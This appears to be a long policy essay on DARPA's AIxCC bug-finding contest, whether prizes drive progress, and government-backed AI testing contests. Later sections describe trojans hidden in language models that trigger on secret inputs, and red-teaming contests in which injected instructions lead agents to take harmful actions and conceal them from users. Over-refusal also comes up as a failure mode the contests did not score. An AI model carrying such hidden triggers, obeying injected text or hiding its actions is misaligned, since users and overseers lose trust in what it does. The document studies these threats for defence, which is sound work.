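The first version of the paper reported that Atlantis, running on the new platform, had found 10 unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them high-severity. The August version lowered this to seven bugs in six projects, one of them high-severity, and its abstract does not explain the change. The revised numbers are safer to use, since early counts of AI-discovered bugs tend to shrink when people check them.

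In April 2026 OpenSSF took on OSS-CRS as a community project. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* says it is a sandbox project, OpenSSF's entry level, and will receive technical guidance and closer contact with maintainers. OpenSSF now also hosts the FuzzingBrain system, and Woeste reports that it has accepted a third tool from the contest. This hosting does not depend on one university or company, but it does not guarantee that anyone will maintain the code. Georgia Tech quotes Chin as saying that the lack of long-term maintenance was one of the original obstacles.

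### What the teams have found since the contest

| Campaign | Flaws | Projects | Response from maintainers | Who supplied the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's follow-on prize, to March 2026 | 83 | More than 30 | Not published | Cybersecurity Dive |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | 62 | 26 | 43 confirmed, including 36 fixed | The team |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed | OpenSSF |
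| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Linux kernel and other software | Not published | OpenSSF |

Adding the rows together would not give a reliable total, because some flaws may appear twice. The FuzzingBrain campaign, for instance, took place while the follow-on prize was open. OpenSSF is not a fully independent source, because it helped with the contest and hosts two of the tools.

All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain gives the most detailed published account. FuzzingBrain used language models to write harnesses for software that lacked them, then ran an ordinary fuzzer on each target, usually for 20 hours or more. In the contest, DARPA supplied the harnesses. One of the flaws it found was in simdutf, a text-conversion library used by the popular JavaScript platform Node.js, and the simdutf maintainers fixed it in their next release.

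These are the team's own figures and need checking. Outsiders can check many of them because the page gives the public issue numbers and code changes. For example, the team lists six fixed flaws in the printing system CUPS, but the names of two suggest they were errors in test harnesses, which no attacker could reach. The severity ratings cover only 57 of the 62 flaws.

Theori has gone furthest in turning its contest work into a business. It sells a service called Xint, and Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that it had found flaws in Redis, Postgres, Python and the core of Apple's operating systems. In September 2026 the company announced that DARPA had chosen Xint to look for flaws in messaging apps used across the Defense Department. In the same announcement, the company named Samsung and Hyundai as customers.

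That announcement, Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026), is a company press release and gives no contract value. It also says that a one-hour scan found three bugs that crashed the Android version of Signal, and that Signal's developers fixed them in version 8.11. The Signal claim is the easiest to check, because Signal's code is public. The DARPA work is research, so it does not show that the armed forces rely on Xint.

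Trail of Bits has mostly kept to open-source software, but it also works with the Department of Health and Human Services on flaws in medical devices. Cybersecurity Dive calls this the biggest success so far with critical infrastructure. Its evidence is a statement by Michael Brown, an engineer at Trail of Bits, that the project has fixed many vulnerabilities, but the article gives no number. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for this work because device makers usually supply their software as binaries, which Buttercup, its contest system, could not handle. AIxCC had dropped the binaries used in CGC, which left a gap in the sector that ARPA-H had joined the contest to protect.

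At least one outside group has clearly used the released material. CSAW's *Applied Research Competition 2026* (2026) page describes a student contest modelled on AIxCC. It runs on the evaluation infrastructure of Team Atlanta, the AIxCC winner, so students don't have to build their own scoring and testing tools. Their starter kit contains two systems based on the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code, but none of the seven AIxCC finalists' systems.

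Public fixes show that the teams' tools can find real bugs in other people's software, but they are much weaker evidence that others have adopted the tools. None of these accounts names an open-source project whose own maintainers routinely run a finalist's system.

### What stands in the way

Cost is the most obvious obstacle for volunteers. DARPA gave each finalist $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits for the final, so that a shortage of either would not limit what the teams tried. That was reasonable for a research contest, but it gave the teams little reason to build tools that a volunteer could run on one machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a track with a small budget.

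The finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools are much cheaper than the frontier companies' own bug-finding products. That may be true, but the finalists' tools compete with those products, and the article includes no side-by-side test.

The systems also needed changes before they could do ordinary work. Their contest reports only had to satisfy a scoring program, but maintainers need explanations they can read. Repairs still need human review too. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the OSS-CRS team found that 20% to 40% of 630 AI-written patches were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check.

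Operators of hospitals, power grids and factories have been slow to take an interest. Nighswander said in the spring of 2026 that Theori had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations. Some operators did not understand how the technology would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others wanted to try it but could not get permission. Even when a good patch exists, operators in this sector may take a long time to install it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, an ARPA-H official said that health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch software.

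Other AI tools face these difficulties too. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, lists cost, a shortage of AI skills and trouble fitting new tools into existing systems among the obstacles to using AI for cyber defence.

Open-source maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. Chin and colleagues describe how curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google sent them reports of valid bugs without fixes. Reports that include a proof and a patch should be more welcome than warnings alone, but somebody still has to read the patch. By February 2026, CUPS had fixed all six of the flaws FuzzingBrain reported, while the Bluetooth software BlueZ had fixed none of its five.

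## Whether the prizes caused the progress

In spring 2026, while the AIxCC finalists were still adapting their systems for ordinary use, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit serious flaws without elaborate systems like theirs. Anyone who wants to copy DARPA therefore has to ask what would have existed by then if the agency had never offered a prize. A contest's effect is the difference between that counterfactual and what actually happened.

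A prize doesn't deserve credit for everything its entrants produced, because some would have done the work anyway and others gave up something useful to enter. A prize may also only make an invention arrive sooner. If a tool would have arrived six months later without the contest, the contest gave the public six extra months of use.

Williams reviewed the research for US agencies in *Innovation inducement prizes*, after Congress passed the general prize law. Williams wrote that the fundamental problem in judging a prize is estimating what would have happened without it, and found very little evidence on which to base policy conclusions.

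### Studies of other prizes

The best evidence comes from Victorian farm machinery. The Royal Agricultural Society of England announced its prizes a year before each annual show and tested the entries on working farms. Between 1839 and 1939, 15,032 inventions competed and the society made 1,986 awards. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched these records with more than 900,000 British patents. They sorted the farm inventions into 12 kinds of technology and tested whether each kind attracted more patents in years when it had a prize, after allowing for national trends.

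From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year timetable. It rewarded machines for tillage and drainage one year, for cultivation and harvesting the next, and for preparing crops and cattle food in the third. The society set this timetable in 1855, so it could hardly have been choosing machines because they were already improving quickly, which would have made the comparison misleading.

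In the rotation years, each extra medal on offer was associated with 8% more patents in that category, and each gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. Brunt and colleagues also did a separate count of only the patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, which suggests the owners thought them valuable. On that measure, an extra medal was associated with 18% more patents and a gold medal with 23% more, though both estimates weakened once the researchers controlled for prize money.

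These results are weaker than they first appear. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents over the whole century. Their gold medal estimates rest on very few cases, because the society announced only 16 gold medals in the years they studied. They also acknowledge that inventors, who knew the timetable, may have held back patents until their category's turn came. A prize could then appear to increase patenting when it had only changed the timing.

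They also tested whether inventors had only switched from one kind of machine to another to compete for the prizes, and found no sign of it. Patents rose even among inventors who never entered, perhaps because the list of prizes showed them what farmers wanted. In the working paper, they concluded that switching could not explain the gains. In the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), *Inducement prizes and innovation*, they allow that it explains part of them.

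Other historical work is less encouraging. Khan's *Inventing Prizes* (2015) argues that famous success stories, such as the British prize for measuring longitude at sea, may be misleading. Khan's *Prestige and Profit* examined several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, which at first refused to reward patented inventions. Inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it instead. AIxCC similarly required finalists to release their code, which gave firms with the most valuable private tools a reason to stay away. The agricultural society let inventors have both the prize and the patent, which may be one reason its contests did better.

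The main modern study concerns the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. For *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Murray, Stern and colleagues observed the contest and interviewed and surveyed people involved. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the prize money, mostly their own funds or those of friends and family. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many teams said that winning was not an important motive, and mentioned publicity, new markets and fun.

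This is evidence that a prize can draw in people and money, but not that efficient cars arrived sooner, because the researchers had no comparable field without a prize. The same is true of the spaceflight prize that Brunt and colleagues mention, in which 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for $10 million.

Some later research compares one kind of prize with another. Graff Zivin and a co-author found that giving all the money to the winner did not lower output on average and raised it among teams. This helps a sponsor design a contest but doesn't show what the entrants would have done without one. In 2020, the Congressional Research Service found little information on whether federal prizes work, and no evaluation since appears to have compared a field that had a federal contest with a similar field that had none.

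An agency could test whether prizes cause progress by listing twenty suitable problems, choosing ten at random for prizes, and comparing progress on the two groups five years later. Williams recommended field experiments, and the idea seems good, although an agency with a single urgent problem could not use it.

### The driverless-car legacy

The case that a prize directly caused progress is strongest for DARPA's desert races, because the progress came so quickly. Driverless vehicles had improved slowly for years under military contracts. No vehicle came close to finishing the first race, but five finished the second one nineteen months later. Sensors and processors did not improve nearly enough in that time to account for the difference.

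The races are also linked to the industry by people who worked in both. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team in 2005, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited engineers from the DARPA teams. The project later became Waymo. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, ran Google's project for several years and then co-founded Aurora, which makes driverless trucks. Kyle Vogt worked on a vehicle for the 2004 race as a student and later co-founded Cruise.

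At least one important product came out of the races too. David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered the first race and then developed a spinning laser sensor that mapped a vehicle's surroundings in every direction. Five of the six vehicles that finished the 2007 race carried it, and for years afterwards it was standard equipment on experimental cars.

But a list of former contestants shows only who the industry hired. Thrun and Urmson were roboticists before they raced, and a company that wanted to build driverless cars would probably have hired people like them anyway. The technology also predated the races. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for most of a trip across the United States, and a German research car drove from Munich to Denmark and back largely on its own.

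Much of the technology the cars needed also came later and from other sources. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in pictures only after 2012, helped by processors designed for video games. Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, thirteen years after the last race. In 2024 it raised $5.6 billion in one funding round, about a thousand times the prize money DARPA paid for the 2005 and 2007 races combined.

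The races very probably caused the leap between 2004 and 2005, and probably helped Google start its driverless-car project when it did. It is much harder to say whether cities would have fewer driverless taxis today without them. Private investors had a strong commercial reason to pay for the rest of the development, but there is no equally obvious market for better tests of AI safety.

### Better models between the AIxCC rounds

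In AIxCC, the share of planted flaws found rose from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final. Commercial language models also improved greatly in the year between the two rounds. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then Claude 4. The finalists could therefore improve their results partly by switching models.

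Zhang and colleagues' tests of simple repair tools suggest how much this mattered. Given working proofs, Claude Code correctly repaired about half of the planted flaws without any of the special engineering the finalists had spent a year on.

Better models can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models. The firm broke the work into small steps that cheaper models could handle, and it still came second. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs with a system that relied mainly on fuzzing and used models for supporting tasks, such as generating the first inputs for a fuzzer to alter.

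An experiment could separate the two causes. Trail of Bits has published its semifinal and final systems, as its engineer Michael Brown noted on DARPA's podcast. Someone could run each system on the same flaws, once with a 2024 model and once with a 2025 model. If the semifinal system did nearly as well as the final one when both used the 2025 model, most of the improvement came from the newer model. Nobody has published such a test, and it becomes harder to run as AI companies withdraw old models.

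### What companies built without a prize

Google, which was not competing for DARPA's prize money, began using language models to write fuzzing harnesses in August 2023, the month DARPA announced AIxCC. In November 2024 it reported that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, had discovered an exploitable memory error in the database SQLite. Google has since added CodeMender, an agent that repairs flaws.

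A single researcher could get results too. In May 2025, a month before the scored final round opened, Sean Heelan reported a zero-day in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He found it using OpenAI's o3 model and no other tools, as he describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. The model read about 12,000 lines of code, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. Heelan was already an expert on that code and chose what to show the model, so its task was much easier than running unattended for 143 hours.

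The companies' models then improved very quickly. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Its successor, Mythos Preview, produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and used it in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software. OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak.

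On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run in which an unreleased model found, proved and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Each flaw would let someone with a limited account take complete control of the machine. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the system examined 2,308 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them and wrote 1,169 working attacks. OpenAI then grouped the variants, leaving 948 distinct flaws.

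OpenAI had done a similar run in July with an earlier model, which found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. By October the cost had fallen to $1,279 each, even though kernel developers had spent three more months fixing flaws. No contest took place between the two runs. OpenAI may have improved its methods as well as its model, but the drop in cost is strong evidence that commercial development can now drive progress in this field without a prize.

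Companies not involved in the contest also made progress. TechSpot (2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects. It also reported that the number of security flaws fixed in each Linux release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

This evidence doesn't clearly show what would have happened without AIxCC. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all supported the contest, so they could learn from it while it ran, and by the time the 2026 results came out, anyone could read the finalists' code. But the companies were already improving their models' programming skills because customers would pay for them, and skill at finding flaws seems to have been largely a by-product. If the companies learned little from the contest, its lead in finding flaws can't have been much more than the roughly eight months between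 the final and Mythos Preview.

### Why $152 and $1,279 are not comparable

OpenAI's cost per flaw is more than eight times DARPA's published cost per task, but the two figures measure different things, so the contest systems were not necessarily cheaper.

| | DARPA's $152 | OpenAI's $1,279 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Any successful submission, including duplicates | A distinct flaw, with a working attack and a proposed patch |
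| Software | Projects with mostly planted flaws, some deliberately easy | The Linux kernel with its normal protections switched on |
| Test of a flaw | The program crashes | The attacker gains full control |
| Costs covered | Cloud computing and model queries | Charges for using the model |

Counting OpenAI's results more as DARPA counted its own would mean recording a separate success for each flaw reproduced, each attack and each patch. The same run would then have produced 1,724 + 1,169 + 948 = 3,841 successes at about $315 each, a quarter of the headline figure.

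Trail of Bits spent $39,600 in the final and found 28 distinct flaws, or about $1,400 per flaw. This is close to OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI got considerably more for its money, because many flaws that crash a program would never let anyone take over a computer. OpenAI also used a model that was more than a year newer.

Neither figure includes salaries, and OpenAI's covers proposed patches that people still had to review. By the end of the ten days spent running the system and analysing the results, kernel developers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, including some fixes they had developed independently.

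### The finalists' reply

The finalists were not much impressed by Mythos. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it was "very cool" but that the contest teams had been used to such capabilities for a while. The dates give this view some support, since Team Atlanta's system found a real bug in SQLite in August 2024, three months before Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found one. But three months is a small lead, and Google had published an earlier version of its agent that June.

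They also say their tools are cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model's output and get only unimportant bugs. This may well be right for a small organisation that needs a predictable bill, though nobody has tested the products side by side. The finalists' systems depend on models sold by these same companies, so the open tools also get cheaper and better as those models do.

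A stronger part of the reply is that the contest built things a company had less reason to build. The finalists' code is open to anyone, whereas Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. DARPA also paid for people to check findings and deal with maintainers, and this work has become the bottleneck. In Project Glasswing, the security firm VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had reported 2,096 to maintainers (cited in Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI Metric*). Only 202 were marked as fixed.

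The AI companies have also started to pay for this work. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from seven companies and company divisions, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to help maintainers handle the large number of reports. OpenSSF, which had advised DARPA on AIxCC, manages the money with another Linux Foundation project. Because OpenSSF existed before the contest, DARPA can't take credit for creating this route to maintainers, only for using it and perhaps strengthening it.

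### New techniques, people, evidence and beliefs

A contest can change a field in several ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

Driller, which members of Shellphish published in 2016, is a good example of a new technique from CGC. It runs an ordinary fuzzer until the fuzzer gets stuck, then uses symbolic execution to work out an input that gets past the obstacle. They tested it on programs from the CGC qualifier, and the combination influenced later research. The case is weaker for Mayhem, the winning system, because its creators had published an early version in 2012, two years before the contest opened. In AIxCC, the finalists found good ways to combine fuzzing with language models, but companies were working on the same idea and soon had better results. AIxCC probably brought these techniques forward by months rather than years.

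Many of the people who later built the driverless-car industry trained and met through the driverless-car races. AIxCC drew more on existing specialists. Brown had worked on AI for software security for about seven years, and Nighswander's team had won a leading hacking contest eight times. They may have concentrated on this problem because of the prize, but nobody has measured what they would otherwise have done. It would help to compare the teams that just qualified for the final with those that just missed. They should have been similar in ability, so any later difference would mostly reflect the $2 million and the extra year. This comparison would only measure the effect of reaching the final, though, and the contest may also have affected teams that didn't.

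The case for AIxCC is strongest on public evidence. The organisers planted the flaws, so they could count how many the systems missed. The 948 flaws OpenAI found in the kernel are an impressive result, but nobody knows how many others remain, and a company chooses which of its runs to publish. Rival companies seem unlikely to submit to the same test without an outside sponsor, or to publish an account as unflattering as that of Zhang and colleagues. Much of this evidence would probably not exist without the contest, however quickly the models had improved.

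Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office that ran AIxCC at the time of the final, said on the agency's podcast in September 2025 that competitors were sceptical of language models at first and expected traditional program analysis to win, but came to see that the models had a great deal to add. Nighswander described a massive shift in what seemed possible. Both accounts come from people involved in the contest, one from the sponsor and one a prizewinner, and anyone who used the new models for two years might have changed their mind without entering. A survey of security researchers who did not enter, taken before and after the contest, would have been far more convincing.

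The contest had one documented influence on an outsider. When Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found a bug in SQLite, its engineers wrote that a bug Team Atlanta found there during the contest had inspired them to look. They had already built the agent, so the contest influenced their choice of target.

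## Competitions that governments have already run on AI models

Competitors in AIxCC used language models to test ordinary software. Governments have also backed contests in which people test AI models. The one most like AIxCC is TrojAI, a US intelligence programme announced in 2019, whose organisers planted flaws in the models.

### Flaws planted in models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the military. It started TrojAI because agencies often use models that somebody else trained, and a hostile supplier could hide a trojan in one. A trojan is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the model's input. For example, a model that screens network traffic might catch every intrusion except those carrying a certain mark, and a buyer who did not know the mark would see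 nothing wrong in testing.

Entrants had to build detectors that examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan. NIST, which houses CAISI, ran the tests with several research laboratories. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors and, towards the end, language models with up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

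In most rounds NIST divided the models into three sets. Anyone could download the first, which came with the answers. NIST kept the second on its own computers and used it to score the detectors, which teams submitted as packaged software. NIST ran the detectors on machines cut off from the internet, and a public leaderboard showed the results. Because a team could submit about every 12 hours, it could gradually tune its detector to the second set without seeing it. NIST held back the third set to detect such tuning.

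The first round supplied 1,000 models to learn from. Later rounds supplied far fewer, sometimes one clean model and one with a trojan, because a real buyer would seldom have many known trojans to study.

IARPA funded TrojAI through research contracts with teams from SRI International, Purdue University and elsewhere. Outsiders could enter the leaderboard if they named a contact at an institution, but there was no prize. Reese and colleagues write that they involved the wider research community less than they had hoped. TrojAI resembled AIxCC in its problems and scoring but paid participants differently, and its experience is some evidence that a leaderboard without prize money attracts few outsiders.

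The testers got better results by combining detectors from different teams than by combining any one team's detectors, although the gain was less consistent on the models that NIST had held back.

### How TrojAI's scoring went wrong

NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the penalty was −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Suppose three detectors wrongly judge that a clean model has a trojan. The first puts the chance of a trojan at 90%, so p = 0.1 and the penalty is 2.3. At 99.9% the penalty is 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite.

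Teams responded by capping their detectors' confidence and spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities. NIST eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to removing trojans as well as finding them. This is the counterpart of patching, and NIST scored it with a product, as CGC had:

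fidelity = (share of the trojan's success removed) × (share of the model's ability kept).

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 40%, and the model's score on an ordinary test falls from 60 to 54, the fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The second factor discourages teams from removing the trojan by damaging the model.

The fidelity score did not work well for language models. NIST measured their ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing scores about 25%. Of the seven entries on a leaderboard from late December 2024, two left the models scoring 25% and 23%, no better than guessing, yet received fidelity scores of 0.30 and 0.22. The best entry received only 0.52. The third-place entry, with 0.45, had the same name as the template code that NIST gave to teams. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing would have removed nearly all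 the credit for a model reduced to guessing.

Detectors that scored high on one set of models could also do much worse on another. In one language model round, four teams' detectors achieved a perfect 1.0 on a test set of just 12 models. When the testers tried those detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round with smaller models, the same kind of change typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. NIST warns on the leaderboard that the results apply only to the particular dataset and do not show how good a detector is in general.

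### Flaws nobody planted

The organisers knew that the models with planted trojans were flawed, but they could not be sure that the other models were sound. Some models learned bad shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit some of these weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, in much the same way as planted ones.

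In AIxCC, a crash proved that a zero-day was real, but TrojAI had no equivalent proof. Its answer key listed a model as clean if nobody had planted a trojan in it, so a detector that reacted to a genuine weakness in a clean model could lose points for a false alarm. Teams had to design filters to suppress these alarms, which made sense for finding sabotage but would be a poor approach to general safety testing, where those weaknesses also matter.

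The testers tried to reduce the confusion by making the models accurate and hard to fool, so that a trojan would stand out from ordinary mistakes. They used 19,264 models in the official rounds and left out another 28,235 that were either spares or not good enough. NIST released these too, but its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns that they might be poorly trained.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation. TrojAI also ended without a way to guarantee that a trojan had been removed. Even so, the programme shows that a government can plant hidden behaviour in thousands of models and score detectors automatically. The largest of those models were small compared with frontier models, and the organisers planted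 only trojans they had thought of themselves.

### The DEF CON event of 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge was much simpler. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence held it at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023 with White House support. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models.

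Anyone at the Defcon conference could take part. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, and the prize was a high-end graphics card. The tasks covered false information, breaches of privacy and harm to society. Human judges decided whether a conversation counted as a success.

The organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reported 2,244 participants. They averaged about 74 messages each, or three or four per task for someone who attempted all 21. This is enough to show that a model's safeguards sometimes fail, but hardly enough to measure how often they fail against someone who persists.

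The organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus (Crouse, 2023, *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*). They published a fuller report in 2024. CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards and that building an AI red-teaming industry would not be easy.

The main doubt about the event's usefulness is whether anyone could act on the results. A programmer can trace a crash to a line of code, but a transcript of a chatbot giving a bad answer shows only that something went wrong in one conversation. It doesn't show how common the problem is, whether it breaks any stated rule, or what would fix it.

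The organisers of the next year's event tried to deal with this by having judges compare findings with the model's documentation. In August 2024, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) explains that they earned cash by showing that the documentation needed to change, for instance because it did not disclose a hazard. However, the judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, so the developer was deciding whether its own documentation was inadequate.

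*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the second event's greater attention to process and rigour. It also asked whether companies were testing much beyond prompts, since typing messages to a model is only one way to attack an AI system.

### Paying people to break AI agents

AISI was more directly involved in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, hosted it on a website where anyone could compete. AISI sponsored it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

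The targets were AI agents, meaning models that can act through tools such as email or a database. Staff from Gray Swan and AISI describe the contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a simulated workplace, a rule the agent should follow and a definition of what counts as breaking it. In one, a medical assistant must not show a patient somebody else's records. Contestants, who did not know which model they were facing, tried to make 22 models break the rules.

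Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly. The $171,800 prize pool was split among rewards for the most successes, the fastest and the first against a given target.

An AI judge assessed each submission first, and contestants could appeal its verdict to human experts at AISI. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, joined as a second judge. Gray Swan (2025) announced the institute's involvement on 2 April, four days before the contest closed, so its contribution was probably small.

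Gray Swan and AISI then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark for testing other models. They kept its leaderboard private to prevent developers from training against known attacks and attackers from copying them.

### The second contest with both governments

Gray Swan ran a follow-up in late 2025 on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. AISI was again a sponsor, and CAISI, the renamed American centre, helped to plan the analysis.

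To succeed, a contestant had to get the agent to take a harmful action and then conceal it in its answer to the user. In most scenarios, a program compared the agent's actions with the forbidden step, and a language model scored the final answer out of 10. Checking whether an agent deleted a file is as objective as checking whether a program crashed, but deciding whether an answer hides the deletion takes judgement. The organisers based the pass mark on experience in earlier contests and did not test it on the new data.

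| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Follow-up, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

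The similar success rates do not show whether models had improved, because the second contest used different scenarios and required concealment. The rates also depend on what the organisers counted. In the second contest, participants could experiment freely before submitting an attack for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded, which was four times the success rate per attempt.

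Success rates differed widely between models, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries for a roughly two-in-three chance of breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 200 for a similar chance against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who could automate the attempts would therefore soon break even the most resistant model.

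The ranking should be treated with some caution because a few skilled contestants supplied a large share of the successes, and contestants chose which models and scenarios to attack. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation leading up to their attack, which a real attacker usually could not, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, which ranked their employers' models, although hiding the models' names from contestants removed one source of bias.

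Neither contest's ranking credited models for being useful, so an agent that refused every request would have had a perfect record. CGC's designers had guarded against this with the availability score. Gray Swan's April 2025 announcement listed over-refusal among the things the judges would assess, but none of the four kinds of failure in the published results covers it.

### What the governments received

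The contests produced data more than tools. DARPA wanted machines that could repeat the work without people, whereas these contestants mostly typed attacks themselves. This difference partly explains why AIxCC's prize money per semifinal team was thousands of times the $86 per person here.

After the second contest, each company received the attacks on its own models and on the openly downloadable ones. AISI and CAISI received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. Those 95 were about 1% of the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run their full benchmark for researchers who ask.

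Access to the full data may be the best reason for a government to take part, since rival companies are unlikely to give one another a list of ways to break their products. CAISI said in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it would use the data to improve its own tests. It also valued how people keep inventing new attacks, while a fixed test goes out of date as developers learn to pass it.

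Neither contest awarded money for making a model safer. They rewarded successful attacks, much as AIxCC rewarded proofs of vulnerabilities, but had no equivalent of AIxCC's rewards for patches. Companies could use the attacks to strengthen their models, but the contests did not score the results.

Gray Swan has continued the series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026, with both governments' centres as partners. The largest contest, in October 2026, had $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection as sponsors, but no government. Companies will evidently pay for this kind of testing themselves, at least when it concerns a security problem that worries their customers.

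Recruiting contestants may be harder than raising money. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has added training for beginners. Participation fell from nearly 2,000 to 464 in the second contest, which is consistent with his account, though that contest was also shorter and offered less money.

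### The British hackathons

In 2026 the UK government ran a series of hackathons in which officials used frontier models to look for flaws in the government's own software. They used the models as tools, as in AIxCC, rather than trying to make them misbehave.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the science department, organised the exercise. Teams from nine public bodies met weekly for a month and scanned code that the government had already published. They worked with specialists from AISI and built their own tools around the models. There was no prize and no common score.

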